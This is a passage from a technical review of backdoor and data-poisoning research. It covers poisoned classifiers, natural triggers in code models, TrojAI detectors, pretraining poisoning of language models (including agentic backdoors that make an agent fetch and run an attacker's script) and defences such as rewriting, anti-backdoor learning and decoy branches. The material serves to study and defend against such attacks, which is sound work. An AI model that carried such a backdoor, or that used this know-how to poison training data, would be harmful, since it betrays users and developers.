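Their data consist of two classes of points, each a Gaussian cloud around its own average, with the same shape. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those points by a distance α in a fixed direction, and gives them the other class's label. (Since π counts only one of two equal classes, the poison fraction of the whole dataset is π/2.) The classifier is a single neuron:

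f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second is β/2 times the square of how far the input lies along a direction u. Training fits w, β and c to minimise the squared difference between output and label.

The first version of the model sets β to zero, which represents a network whose internal features hardly change during training, so that it learns only how to combine them. The poisoned points tilt w against the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. At test time, a triggered input lies a distance α along the trigger, so its score changes by an amount proportional to πα². The strength α enters once through the tilt and once through the test input, as the size of the mark did in the example above.

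In the second version, u points along the trigger, corrected for the shape of the clouds. This represents a network that has learned a feature for detecting the trigger. Training now makes β proportional to πα². The neuron squares a triggered input's distance along u, which is about α, so the input's score changes by an amount proportional to πα⁴.

When the poison is rare and the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes, the attack success rates approach

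fixed features: Φ(−S + B·πα²/(πα² + 2))

learned features: Φ(−S + B·πα⁴/(πα⁴ + 4))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, S measures how well separated the classes are, and B is (1 + 2S²)/S. The strength α is measured in standard deviations of the ordinary variation within a class.

To keep the success rate the same, the attacker has to keep πα² constant with fixed features and πα⁴ constant with learned ones, so the required strength is proportional to π^(−1/2) and π^(−1/4), respectively. With a hundredth of the poison, the trigger must be 10 times as strong with fixed features but only about 3.2 times as strong with learned ones. The table applies the formulas to a target success rate of 90% and S = 1.5, which gives a clean accuracy of 93%.

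| Share of the class poisoned | Strength needed, fixed features | Strength needed, learned features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 19 |

Someone who assumed fixed features would therefore overestimate the trigger size an attacker needs by a factor of 4 in the first row and 13 in the second. Learned features let the attack work with a smaller trigger but do not raise its maximum success rate, which in this example is about 98.5% for both fixed and learned features.

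The formulas also explain why clean accuracy barely changes. To first order in π, the attacked class loses as much accuracy as the other class gains, so the average changes only in proportion to π². A defender could in principle detect the change by measuring each class separately, but with 1% poison it is only about 0.3 percentage points per class.

A trigger's strength in these units depends on its direction. Seddik and Seddik's formula implies that a trigger must be larger to be equally strong in a direction where the data vary a lot, since a shift of a given size amounts to fewer standard deviations there. However, they write that the trigger can be smaller in such a direction.

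The largest idealisation is that they set u by hand. They also tested learning u during training, with 10% poison and S = 1.5. The learned u had an alignment with the trigger (1 is perfect) of 0.95 for a trigger of strength 4 and 0.64 for one of strength 16, and the success rate was within 0.03 of the best possible with any direction. Partial alignment is enough because the squared term dominates once the alignment exceeds roughly π^(1/4), which is 0.56 for 10% poison and 0.1 for 0.01%. A random direction in a 784-pixel image would typically have an alignment of about 0.04, so a network with random, frozen features would behave like the linear model at both poison fractions.

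For the image experiments, Seddik and Seddik measured the averages and variation of two classes from each of three image collections, then drew artificial Gaussian points with the same statistics. The trigger strengths needed for neurons fitted to those points closely followed both laws, for poison fractions from 1% to 36%. These results show that the formulas work for finite samples with image-like statistics, but the experiments did not test them on real images, whose variation is not Gaussian.

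The table of success rates is harder to interpret. For handwritten digits, it lists a clean accuracy of 97% with learned features and 85% with fixed ones. If both classes are Gaussian clouds of the same shape, no rule can beat the best linear one, so the squared term could not add 12 points of accuracy. The table may come from a different experiment.

Seddik and Seddik also trained two larger networks, one with nearly frozen features and one that learned its features. The network that learned its features could be attacked with a weaker trigger at every poison fraction and on every dataset. This supports the direction of their result in networks larger than one neuron, though the paper gives no details of the architecture. They suggest that their theory explains why the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a language model hardly grows with its training data. But in their theory,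 a trigger of fixed strength requires poisoning a fixed fraction of the data, so the number of poisoned examples would have to grow with the dataset.

### Is a trigger just another spurious feature?

In a backdoored image classifier, the trigger is another input feature that predicts a label. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that this is true in general, and that nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature without further assumptions about the data or the attack.

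To support this, they pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet's pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. Networks trained on the altered dataset tended to classify any picture with a hat as a cat. The hats were a planted trigger, but a dataset in which many cats happened to wear hats would have had the same effect. An attacker may not need to alter the training data at all. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and other researchers had found that adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to label an image "deer".

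The argument is sound if the defender has only the dataset, for the same reason that training data alone cannot reveal which of two perfectly predictive rules the designers wanted. Defenders often know more than that, such as who supplied each image. Even so, the argument is useful because it exposes what existing defences assume, and so how an attacker can avoid them:

- Some defences assume that poisoned images stand out from the rest in the network's internal representation. Attackers who know this can design poison that blends in.
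- Others assume that the trigger is small, which a hat is not.
- Others assume that poisoned examples do not help the network classify clean ones. Poisoned images with correct labels can.
- Defences with mathematical guarantees assume that features found in many examples are enough for good accuracy. Real datasets also contain useful features that are rare, so these defences can guarantee protection only against very small attacks if they are to stay accurate.

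Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define g(k) as the network's average output on examples with a certain feature after training on exactly k examples that have it. The feature's strength at k is g(k+1) − g(k), the effect of adding one more such example. For a working backdoor, g is low when k is zero and high once all the poisoned examples are included, so it must rise steeply in between. If a natural feature of the same size were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, and defenders would have no reason to remove the planted one first.

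To find the strongest feature without knowing what it is, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks for each attack, usually on random halves of the data. From these they estimated how much each training image affects the output on every other image. Poisoned images should strongly support one another, so they searched for groups of images with the greatest mutual support. Because an exact search would take too long, they started from random groups, repeatedly swapped images to improve them, and scored each image by how often it ended up in a group. They then removed the top-scoring 10% of images and retrained.

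This raised accuracy on marked images to between 83.1% and 85.1% in all eight attacks, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about 1.5 to 3.5 points. An earlier method, inverse self-paced learning, did slightly better in six of the attacks but reached only 71.3% in the attack with 10% undistorted, correctly labelled poison.

The assumption failed at first for one attack, which changed the labels of 5% of the images. Half of the dataset still contained enough poisoned images for the model to learn the backdoor fully, so adding another one made no difference. By the definition above, this very effective trigger had a strength of almost zero. The researchers had to train on 30% of the data instead and remove 20% of the images. A defender who did not know about the attack would have to guess that these changes were necessary.

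### Triggers in models that nobody attacked

If triggers and natural features differ only in origin, ordinary models should contain triggers too. Researchers look for them with trigger inversion, a method designed to recover planted triggers. It searches for a pattern that changes a model's answers to a chosen class when added to many different inputs.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, applied it to language models for program code that were trained on clean data. In one task, the model classifies whether a piece of C code contains a defect, and the researchers searched for variable names that would reverse its answer. On average, the names they found succeeded 68% of the time with UniXcoder, 38% with CodeBERT and 6% with CodeT5. Planted triggers succeeded almost every time with all three. In code summarisation tests, names found for the larger models StarCoder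 and DeepSeek-Coder reversed a chosen word, such as "open" to "close", in only about 5% and 7% of cases.

The natural triggers were weaker than planted ones, but a defence that looks for clusters of triggered inputs would probably miss them. In a CodeBERT model with a planted backdoor, inputs carrying the trigger formed a separate cluster in the deeper layers, while in the clean model, inputs with natural triggers stayed mixed with ordinary ones.

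Some of these triggers may not be shortcuts learned from the data. The variable name "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice" made CodeBERT call defective code safe, but only two of the 27,318 code samples in the dataset contain "Token" and none contains "Choice". The search may have found a weakness of the network that has little to do with any pattern in its training data. In a more natural example, renaming a variable from "path" to "filename" moved a piece of code with a password-like key written into it from sixth to second place in a search for "Read credentials from file". "Filename" appears in 3.7% of the samples in that dataset and is a reasonable clue that code involves files.

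Reese and colleagues report a similar search on image classifiers for traffic signs, some clean and some with planted triggers. They optimised patches of several sizes, placed on the sign or in the background. Large patches fooled clean and backdoored models alike. Small patches covering 5–15% of the sign were the most informative, because the planted triggers had about the same size and position. Some of these small patches fooled backdoored models more than 80% of the time, but in many of these cases the search had rediscovered the planted trigger. When the search started from a class the attacker had targeted, 73% of the patches that exceeded 80% led to the attacker's chosen label. Apart from such rediscoveries, no small patch on a sign exceeded 80%, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time.

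The patches' effect depended on their content. Small patches of random noise or pictures of unfamiliar signs had little effect. Plain black patches sometimes worked, but not as well as optimised ones.

Natural triggers can also be properties of a whole scene. Reese and colleagues describe a classifier that associates playing fields with schools, so someone could disguise a military base by building a football pitch on it. They tested whether a real satellite-image classifier depended on the time of day, season, location and cloud cover. Its error rate on military facilities was significantly different for photographs taken between eight and nine in the morning. The test assumes that these properties are independent of one another, so the difference may be due to something associated with the hour, such as the region, rather than the hour itself.

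In the results so far, planted triggers are usually much more reliable than natural ones. This supports the idea that a planted trigger is an unusually strong feature, but reliability doesn't give defenders a sharp boundary between the two kinds. An attacker can plant a weak trigger, and natural triggers can work most of the time, as they did for UniXcoder.

### Detection and false alarms in TrojAI

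The traffic-sign study was part of TrojAI, the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity's programme to develop detectors for backdoored models. ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor.) In a series of rounds, research teams submitted programs to classify unfamiliar models as clean or backdoored. The rounds began with image classifiers and later included language models, game-playing agents and malware detectors.

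The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models for which the teams had comparable clean and backdoored examples, but became less effective as models grew. Trigger inversion needs much more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful method, especially in the later rounds with larger models. Detectors tended to overfit to the settings of a particular round. Combining detectors from different teams gave better results than combining those from one team.

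False alarms remained a problem. For each of the first twelve rounds, the evaluators counted the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misjudged. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine rounds, which included both image and text models, and 3% or less in the other three. In the fifth round, for example, there were 36 out of 252.

Natural triggers may explain these false alarms, since trigger inversion could find one in a clean model and cause the model to be flagged as backdoored. The evidence for this is indirect. In some rounds, the misjudged models had been trained more on deliberately perturbed inputs than other clean models had. In the fifth round, half of the misjudged models had been trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of eleven possible datasets. But many models with the same settings caused no false alarms, and the evaluators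 did not establish that the misjudged ones contained natural triggers.

Reese and colleagues are somewhat inconsistent about whether natural weaknesses cause false alarms. They write in their concluding chapter that these weaknesses often do, but conclude in the traffic-sign study that they did not appear to distort the programme's measurements. The second conclusion comes from a round in which only one of 108 clean models was misjudged by at least half of the detectors. With so few shared false alarms, the study cannot show what caused them in other rounds.

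Detectors had mixed results on weaker backdoors, which resemble natural triggers more closely. The evaluators ran existing detectors on models whose planted triggers had been too unreliable for the official tests. For question-answering models, AUC typically fell by less than 0.05. For larger language models, the four best detectors had all separated clean models from backdoored ones perfectly in the official test, but on 12 models with less reliable triggers, their results varied widely, and the worst did little better than guessing.

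Finding a backdoor does not make the model safe to use. Researchers have tried to remove backdoors by training the model further, by deleting suspicious neurons, and by training a new model to imitate the old one. These methods could lower the attack success rate, but Reese and colleagues say that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance is still an unsolved problem.

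## Backdoors from poisoned pretraining text

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Large models train on trillions of tokens, mostly from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker who gets documents into this text can link a trigger to a behaviour without any access to the model. Developers then fine-tune the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so the backdoor is of little use unless it survives fine-tuning.

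In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. Three of their attacks used a trigger to make the model output gibberish, repeat its private instructions or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and taught the model a preference, such as favoring one printer brand over another. After fine-tuning, every attack except the one meant to make the model comply with harmful requests still had a measurable effect, and the gibberish attack worked even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

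But 0.1% of a trillion-token training set is a billion tokens. If attackers had to control a fixed percentage of the text, larger models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and each size was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio. The two smaller sizes were also trained on half and twice as much text, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and each combination of model size, dataset size and poison count was trained three times with different random seeds.

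The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the output. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is. At a perplexity of 50, each token is as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant the text was noticeably worse.

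After training with 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed at every size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The table shows this number as a share of each standard dataset.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
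| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

If the attack had needed the same percentage at every size, the largest model would have required about 5,400 documents instead of 250.

The effect varied somewhat with model size. In graphs from Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 or more in the others, even though the smallest model had the highest share of poisoned documents in its training data. With 500 documents, the increases were similar across all four sizes.

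Model size and data grew together in these runs, so the larger models' ability to learn more from each example might have offset the dilution. The runs with half and double the data are evidence against this. They varied the data fourfold at a fixed model size, and the backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also varied the data a hundredfold in fine-tuning. They taught Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and fitted a formula to the attack success rate:

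0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and about 34 out of 100,000. The researchers warn that slightly different data could have led to a different formula.

The classifier of horses and dogs in the previous section suggests why clean data dilute the poison so little. The mark has to outweigh the animal, whose weight grows only roughly as the logarithm of the number of unmarked pictures. If the classifier sees each example once, with a step size of 0.1, the attacker needs roughly 105 marked horses among a million examples and 150 among 100 million. (The scaling theory in the same section requires a fixed percentage because it assumes that training reaches the best fit to the whole dataset, which depends only on proportions.)

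A rare trigger string is like the mark in that ordinary text almost never contains it. This reasoning would not apply to poison without a trigger. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that the success of one such attack on fine-tuning data depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number.

Gibberish is also an unusually easy behaviour to learn, since the model only has to make its output random. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pretraining. Developers can test whether a trigger stops a model from refusing harmful requests only after they have taught it to refuse. The number of poisoned examples also determined success when the trigger switched a 6.9-billion-parameter model from English to German, but that behaviour is simple too. The study does not establish whether the number needed stays nearly constant for larger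 models and more complex behaviours, or whether the backdoors survive realistic fine-tuning.

Further training on clean text slowly reduced the German backdoor, and fine-tuning on German questions with English answers nearly removed it. But the second method trained the model directly against the planted behaviour, which developers can do only if they know what that behaviour is. Zhang and colleagues' backdoor for harmful requests did not survive safety fine-tuning, perhaps because that training also opposed the planted behaviour directly, by teaching the model to refuse such requests.

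### A backdoor that survives an agent's training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor meant to trigger a more dangerous behaviour, making an agent run a script from the attacker's server. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The fine-tuning had three stages: training on example answers, training on preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded working commands.

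One trigger was a string of rare characters in text attached to the task, such as a chat message. The other was a company's name in a file path, which can appear in a user's request without the attacker doing anything. The table shows the results after all three stages, with 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned.

| Parameters | Company name: at least once in 32 tries | Company name: per try | Rare string: at least once in 32 tries | Rare string: per try |
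|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues counted a request as a success if the agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries, which gave their main figures of about 92% and 10%. This is a reasonable measure of the danger because an attacker may get many chances, but the rates per try are much lower. The rare string's successes were also concentrated in a few requests, and it worked in about 17% of tries on those.

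Fine-tuning made the backdoor trigger more often rather than removing it. Right after pretraining, the largest model produced the command for only 30.2% of requests containing the company name, probably because it had not yet learned the agent's conversation format. The figure rose to 92.0% after the first stage of fine-tuning and barely changed in the next two. Models trained without the poisoned text never produced the command, and the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

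The comparison between the two triggers is flawed because the researchers tested them on different kinds of requests. For the company name, they used requests to set up a machine, where running a downloaded script is a natural step. For the rare string, they excluded such requests because these might set off the backdoor by themselves. They report no test of setup requests without the company name, so the type of request may account for some of the 92.7%.

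Success rose with model size for both triggers. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite after fine-tuning, for poison that made models favor one of two companies. Before fine-tuning, 0.1% poison shifted preferences by about 20 percentage points at every size from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, the shift was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. This study used poison without a trigger and smaller models, so the two studies don't show whether larger models are more vulnerable in general.

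### Comparing the doses

Hu and colleagues' main experiments used 100 million poisoned tokens (0.1% of 100 billion), about 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

The closest comparison is a run at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, which used 2,500 much shorter documents of about 200 tokens each. Together they contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents that reliably made Souly and colleagues' models produce gibberish. But in Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter agent, the rare string produced the attacker's command at least once for 1.4% of requests, and in only about 22 of 32,000 tries (0.07%). With 250 of the short documents, the attack failed completely in all five runs, which covered three model sizes.

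Even the 1.4% is uncertain, because it comes from one run, and another run with 20 times as many poisoned documents reached only 0.8%. The same tasks never produced the command without the trigger, so the effect, though very small, is probably real.

The two studies are compatible. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed hardly grows with the dataset, but they did not show that the same number is enough for every behaviour. Hu and colleagues' agent had to reproduce a particular command in a conversation format that was absent from the poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues also measured the agent's behaviour after all fine-tuning, whereas Souly and colleagues measured gibberish output before any. Hu and colleagues' main runs all used 100 billion tokens, so these runs do not show whether the number of documents needed for this behaviour would grow with more data.

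### Filtering and rewriting the text

Developers filter web text for quality, which incidentally removes some poison. Graf and colleagues simulated poisoned comments on web pages and followed them through a public filtering process. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and the filters kept 5.5% of the remaining pages. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13% chance that a poisoning attempt on a random page reaches the training data, so an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents in. The real chance may be lower, because the estimate assumes the attacker can post in every comment section, and only about 23% of the pages with comments accepted them without an account.

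A more active defence is to have a language model rewrite the training text, which can remove a trigger that nobody has identified. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) proposes retrieving similar examples from a harmless collection for each training example and giving them to the rewriting model as a guide. The developer then fine-tunes on the rewritten data. The table compares this method with other defences. The attack success rates are averages over five attacks and four models, while the running times are for one of those attacks on one model.

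| Defence | Attack success rate | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | None |
| Rewriting with harmless examples | 30.7% | 38.5% |
| Rewriting without examples | 40.2% | 14% |
| CROW (changes how the model is fine-tuned) | 68.6% | 95.5% |
| CleanGen (checks the output as the model writes it) | 49.0% | 619% |

Rewriting with examples did not lower average scores on seven standard benchmarks, but the triggers still worked almost a third of the time. Rewriting also only partly restored safety when the poison had no triggers. One Llama model complied with 2.1% of harmful requests before poisoning, 72.0% after it, and 33.4% when the researchers rewrote the poisoned data first.

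Halloran and Bhatt tested only fine-tuning data. Graf and colleagues tried a simpler kind of rewriting on web text and measured how much of the poison remained, but did not train models on the rewritten text. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents and a trigger for harmful requests in 6.7%, but claims in plain prose that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. This suggests that rewriting may work poorly against Hu and colleagues' most effective poison, which stated its rule in ordinary prose, although neither rewriting study tested this.

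The added computation would also be different in pretraining. Halloran and Bhatt rewrote each example once and trained on it five times, whereas pretraining uses most text only once or a few times. By a common estimate, reading or writing a token takes 2 operations per parameter, and training on one takes 6. Rewriting a corpus with an 8-billion-parameter model, the size Halloran and Bhatt used, would take about a third more computation than training a 4-billion-parameter model on it once. For a 400-billion-parameter model, rewriting would add about 1% to the training computation. Neither figure includes reading the retrieved examples.

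Since no filter is likely to catch everything, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, restricting what the agent can access, and asking a person to confirm risky actions. These measures do not require knowing the trigger, but they would not stop a model from producing gibberish or recommending a particular company.

### Are these triggers shortcuts?

In the poisoned documents, a rare trigger string predicts what comes next very reliably, and a network can easily detect it. In these respects it is like the shortcuts in earlier sections, which helps explain why a few hundred documents can be enough. Clean fine-tuning examples do not contain the trigger, so they give the model little reason to unlearn the link. (Fine-tuning prompts can also become triggers by accident.)

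However, gibberish does follow the trigger in poisoned documents, so a model that predicts it there is doing its training task correctly. Simplicity bias, the tendency to learn easy features over hard ones, explains little here because the trigger does not replace a harder rule that the model should have learned.

The idea of a shortcut also doesn't explain a result from Hu and colleagues, who compared two kinds of poison. One demonstrated the behaviour in imitation conversations, and the other stated the rule in ordinary prose. In the largest model, the prose worked far better. With the company name, it succeeded in at least one of 32 tries for 92.7% of requests, compared with 3.2% for the conversations. With the rare string, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%. A model that learned surface patterns should have responded more strongly to the conversations, because they looked more like what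 the agent would later see.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learned something like a belief from the prose and could apply it in a new format, whereas the conversations trained a response that later fine-tuning overwrote. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly, and the prose documents also varied more in style, which could also explain the difference. After the first stage of fine-tuning, the company-name trigger worked about as well on new file paths (92.0%) as on those in the poison (92.2%), so the model had not just memorised particular paths. It might still have been reacting only to the company's name, or to any request to set up a machine.

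## Decoys that catch backdoors and adversarial inputs

Backdoors are hard to remove from a trained model, so some defenders try to keep the network from learning them. They don't know what the trigger is or which training examples contain it, but an effective trigger is usually an easy pattern, and networks tend to learn easy patterns first. Defenders may therefore be able to identify poisoned examples by the order in which the network learns its training data. They can also build a decoy, an easy path in the network that learns the trigger before the rest of the network does.

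### Poisoned examples that the network learns first

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the training loss on poisoned and clean images separately. For all nine attacks, the loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean images during the first few passes through the data. For six of them, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two passes. It generally fell faster for stronger attacks.

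Deleting the images with the lowest loss early in training can leave a backdoor in place, because some poisoned images still have a high loss and certain attacks work with as few as 50 of them. Later in training, many clean images have a low loss too. Li and colleagues' method therefore first widens the gap in loss between poisoned and clean images, then uses a small sample of poisoned images to undo the backdoor.

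The first stage lasts for 20 of the 100 passes and replaces each example's loss ℓ with

sign(ℓ − γ)·ℓ

where γ is 0.5. While ℓ is above 0.5, training lowers it as usual. Once it drops below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes it back up. A loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the label a probability of about 61%, so it cannot become certain about ordinary images. The rule applies to poisoned images too, but Li and colleagues argue that their loss falls too fast for the rule to hold it there. At the end of this stage, the developer sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which is 500 of the 50,000.

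In the second stage, the network minimises its average loss on the other 99% of images minus its average loss on the isolated 1%. Subtracting the loss on the isolated images trains the network to stop giving them their labels. Even if all 500 are poisoned, another 4,500 poisoned images remain in the ordinary training data and continue to reinforce the backdoor. But the two averages count equally, so the 500 isolated images together have 11 times the weight of those 4,500. The poisoned images all share a target label, and usually a trigger, so unlearning the link between trigger and label on some of them can break it for the rest.

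The table shows the attack success rate after this treatment for different poison fractions. The method isolated only 1% of the images each time.

| Attack | 10% poisoned | 50% poisoned | 70% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small patch) | 3.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Trojan (optimised patch) | 3.8% | 16.1% | 29.3% |
| Blend (second image faintly overlaid) | 16.2% | 27.3% | 62.3% |
| Dynamic (different trigger for each image) | 18.5% | 25.7% | 69.4% |

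The weights help explain the decline. At a 50% poisoning rate, the isolated images have only twice the weight of the poisoned ones left behind, and at 70% only 1.4 times.

Across ten attacks with 10% poison, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 7.7%. Clean accuracy averaged 84.8%, slightly above the 83.6% of the undefended models but below the 89.1% of a model trained on clean data.

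### When the poison is slow to learn

Li and colleagues argue that fast learning is a fundamental weakness of backdoors, because a trigger that is hard to learn would not work well. But *BackdoorBench* found that with BadNets, the simplest attack, the loss sometimes fell more slowly on poisoned images than on clean ones, yet the attack still had a high success rate on the trained model.

The likely reason is data augmentation, which randomly crops or otherwise alters training images and can disrupt a small patch. Li and colleagues ran their attacks without augmentation because it weakens backdoors. But they used it when testing defences, and their own defence still worked against BadNets, so augmentation does not always defeat the method.

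The number of poisoned examples also matters. For the Blend attack, *BackdoorBench* found that at every poison fraction, poisoned examples produced larger gradients than clean ones, and that these gradients pointed in more similar directions. But at 0.1%, there were too few poisoned examples to dominate the updates.

Anti-Backdoor Learning can fail completely if the network is slow to learn the trigger. *BackdoorBench* tested the method against an attack that keeps the correct labels. With 10% of the training images poisoned, all 500 images that the method isolated were poisoned, but with 5% poisoned, none were. The result at 5% is worse than chance, since a random 500 would have included about 25 poisoned images. The distortion this attack adds to images may have kept their loss high until the network learned the trigger. When isolation fails this way, the second stage unlearns 500 clean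 images and leaves every poisoned one in the training data.

The method also isolates 1% of the images when nobody has attacked the dataset. Li and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than one percentage point. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a fall from 91.2% to 70.4%. They were comparing the method with their own defence and may not have tuned it as carefully, but a difference this large suggests that the method is sensitive to its settings.

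### A honeypot for language models

Fine-tuning can also reverse the order of learning. In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) cite earlier work in which pretrained language models learned the intended task first and the backdoor later. This is plausible because pretraining has already taught the model much of what the task requires. Their own defence relies instead on a difference in where the useful information appears in the network.

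Tang and colleagues poisoned 5% of a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative. The trigger was either the meaningless word "bb" or a Biblical writing style. They froze RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and trained small classifiers on the output of its different layers. The classifiers attached to the lowest layers quickly learned the labels of the poisoned reviews but did poorly on the clean ones. Lower layers mostly represent words and grammar, which are enough to recognise these triggers, but classifying a review as positive or negative depends on its meaning.

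The defence attaches a "honeypot", a small classifier of this kind, to a low layer and trains it alongside the main model. The honeypot's loss is

(1 − p^q)/q

where p is the probability it gives to the label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^q. If q is 1, an example with a probability of 0.9 gets a multiplier nine times as large as one with a probability of 0.1. The honeypot therefore concentrates on the examples it already finds easy, most of which are poisoned.

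For each example, the method divides the honeypot's loss by the main model's recent average loss. A low ratio means the example is much easier for the honeypot than for the main model, so it gets little or no weight in the main model's training. As the main model improves on clean examples, their ratios rise further above those of the poisoned examples. The developer discards the honeypot after training.

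Triggers based on style or sentence structure had been hard for earlier defences to stop. Tang and colleagues report that their method reduced these attacks' success rate to about 20%, compared with 60% for the best previous method. Their language experiments used BERT and RoBERTa, which are far smaller than current language models. The honeypot would probably also miss triggers that depend on a text's meaning, because the lower layers would contain too little information to recognise them.

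### A branch that absorbs the trigger

Zhu and colleagues adapted the idea to image classifiers trained from scratch. In a pretrained network, poisoned images form a fairly separate cluster from the start, but in a randomly initialised one they are mixed with the clean images. The researchers added a separate shallow branch that runs directly from the image to the final classifier, instead of attaching a honeypot to the network's own layers. For one 16-layer network, the branch had only two convolutional blocks, each with an attention map that emphasises some parts of the image.

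To see why the branch might protect the main network, suppose there are ten classes and the model averages the two branches' probabilities. At the start, both branches assign a probability of 0.1 to a poisoned image's target label, so the loss is −log 0.1, or 2.3. The shallow branch then learns the trigger and raises its probability to nearly 1. The average rises to 0.55 and the loss falls to 0.6, although the main network has learned nothing. The gradient on the main network's score for that label falls to 0.1/0.55, or 18%, of its initial value.

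Training thus pushes the main network much less towards learning the trigger, but some pressure remains because learning it would lower the loss further. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the main network eventually memorises the backdoor unless something prevents it. When they trained with the branch but without the additional losses described below, the BadNets attack still succeeded 99.9% of the time.

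They also measured the gradients at the two branches' outputs. For poisoned images, the ratio of the shallow branch's gradient to the main network's started at about 1 and within six passes rose above 20 for BadNets and above 1,000 for some attacks that keep the correct labels. For clean images it stayed near 1. This fits their explanation, but a branch's output gradient also vanishes when the branch is highly confident in its prediction. In attacks that keep the correct labels, the poisoned images belong to the target class, so the main network may have been confident about them because of their normal features.

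The full method uses the branch's early lead and then maintains it:

1. For the first pass through the data, both branches train on the ordinary classification loss. The shallow branch learns the trigger and a few easy clean images.
2. From the second pass, extra losses penalise the branches for having similar features or similar predictions for the same image. They also keep the shallow branch close to the features it had for each label in the previous pass, and push the main network away from those features.
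3. For each image, the model gives more weight to whichever branch is less certain. The main network can then learn the easy clean images that the shallow branch is already certain about.
4. After training, the developer deletes the shallow branch.

At first, the third step also gives the main network more weight on poisoned images. The penalty for similar predictions prevents the main network from copying the shallow branch's answer, so it learns to put those images confidently in some other class. Fixed weights worked less well. Equal weights stopped BadNets but reduced clean accuracy to 82.2%, while giving the main network 90% of the weight kept accuracy at 88.7% but let the attack succeed 92.3% of the time.

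Skip connections, which carry a layer's input around it unchanged, provide separate evidence that backdoors use short paths. *Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts* (2022) reports that weakening some of these connections in a backdoored model lowered the attack success rate faster than it lowered clean accuracy. But weakening them during training had almost no effect on the backdoor, so a trigger may use a short path when one is available but does not need one.

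### How well the branch works

Zhu and colleagues used a poison fraction of 10% in their main comparisons. The table gives averages over ten attacks for CIFAR-10, five for CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and seven for traffic signs. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then attack success rate.

| Dataset | No defence | Anti-Backdoor Learning | Decoy branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.5%, 94.5% | 83.7%, 28.2% | 93.4%, 0.4% |
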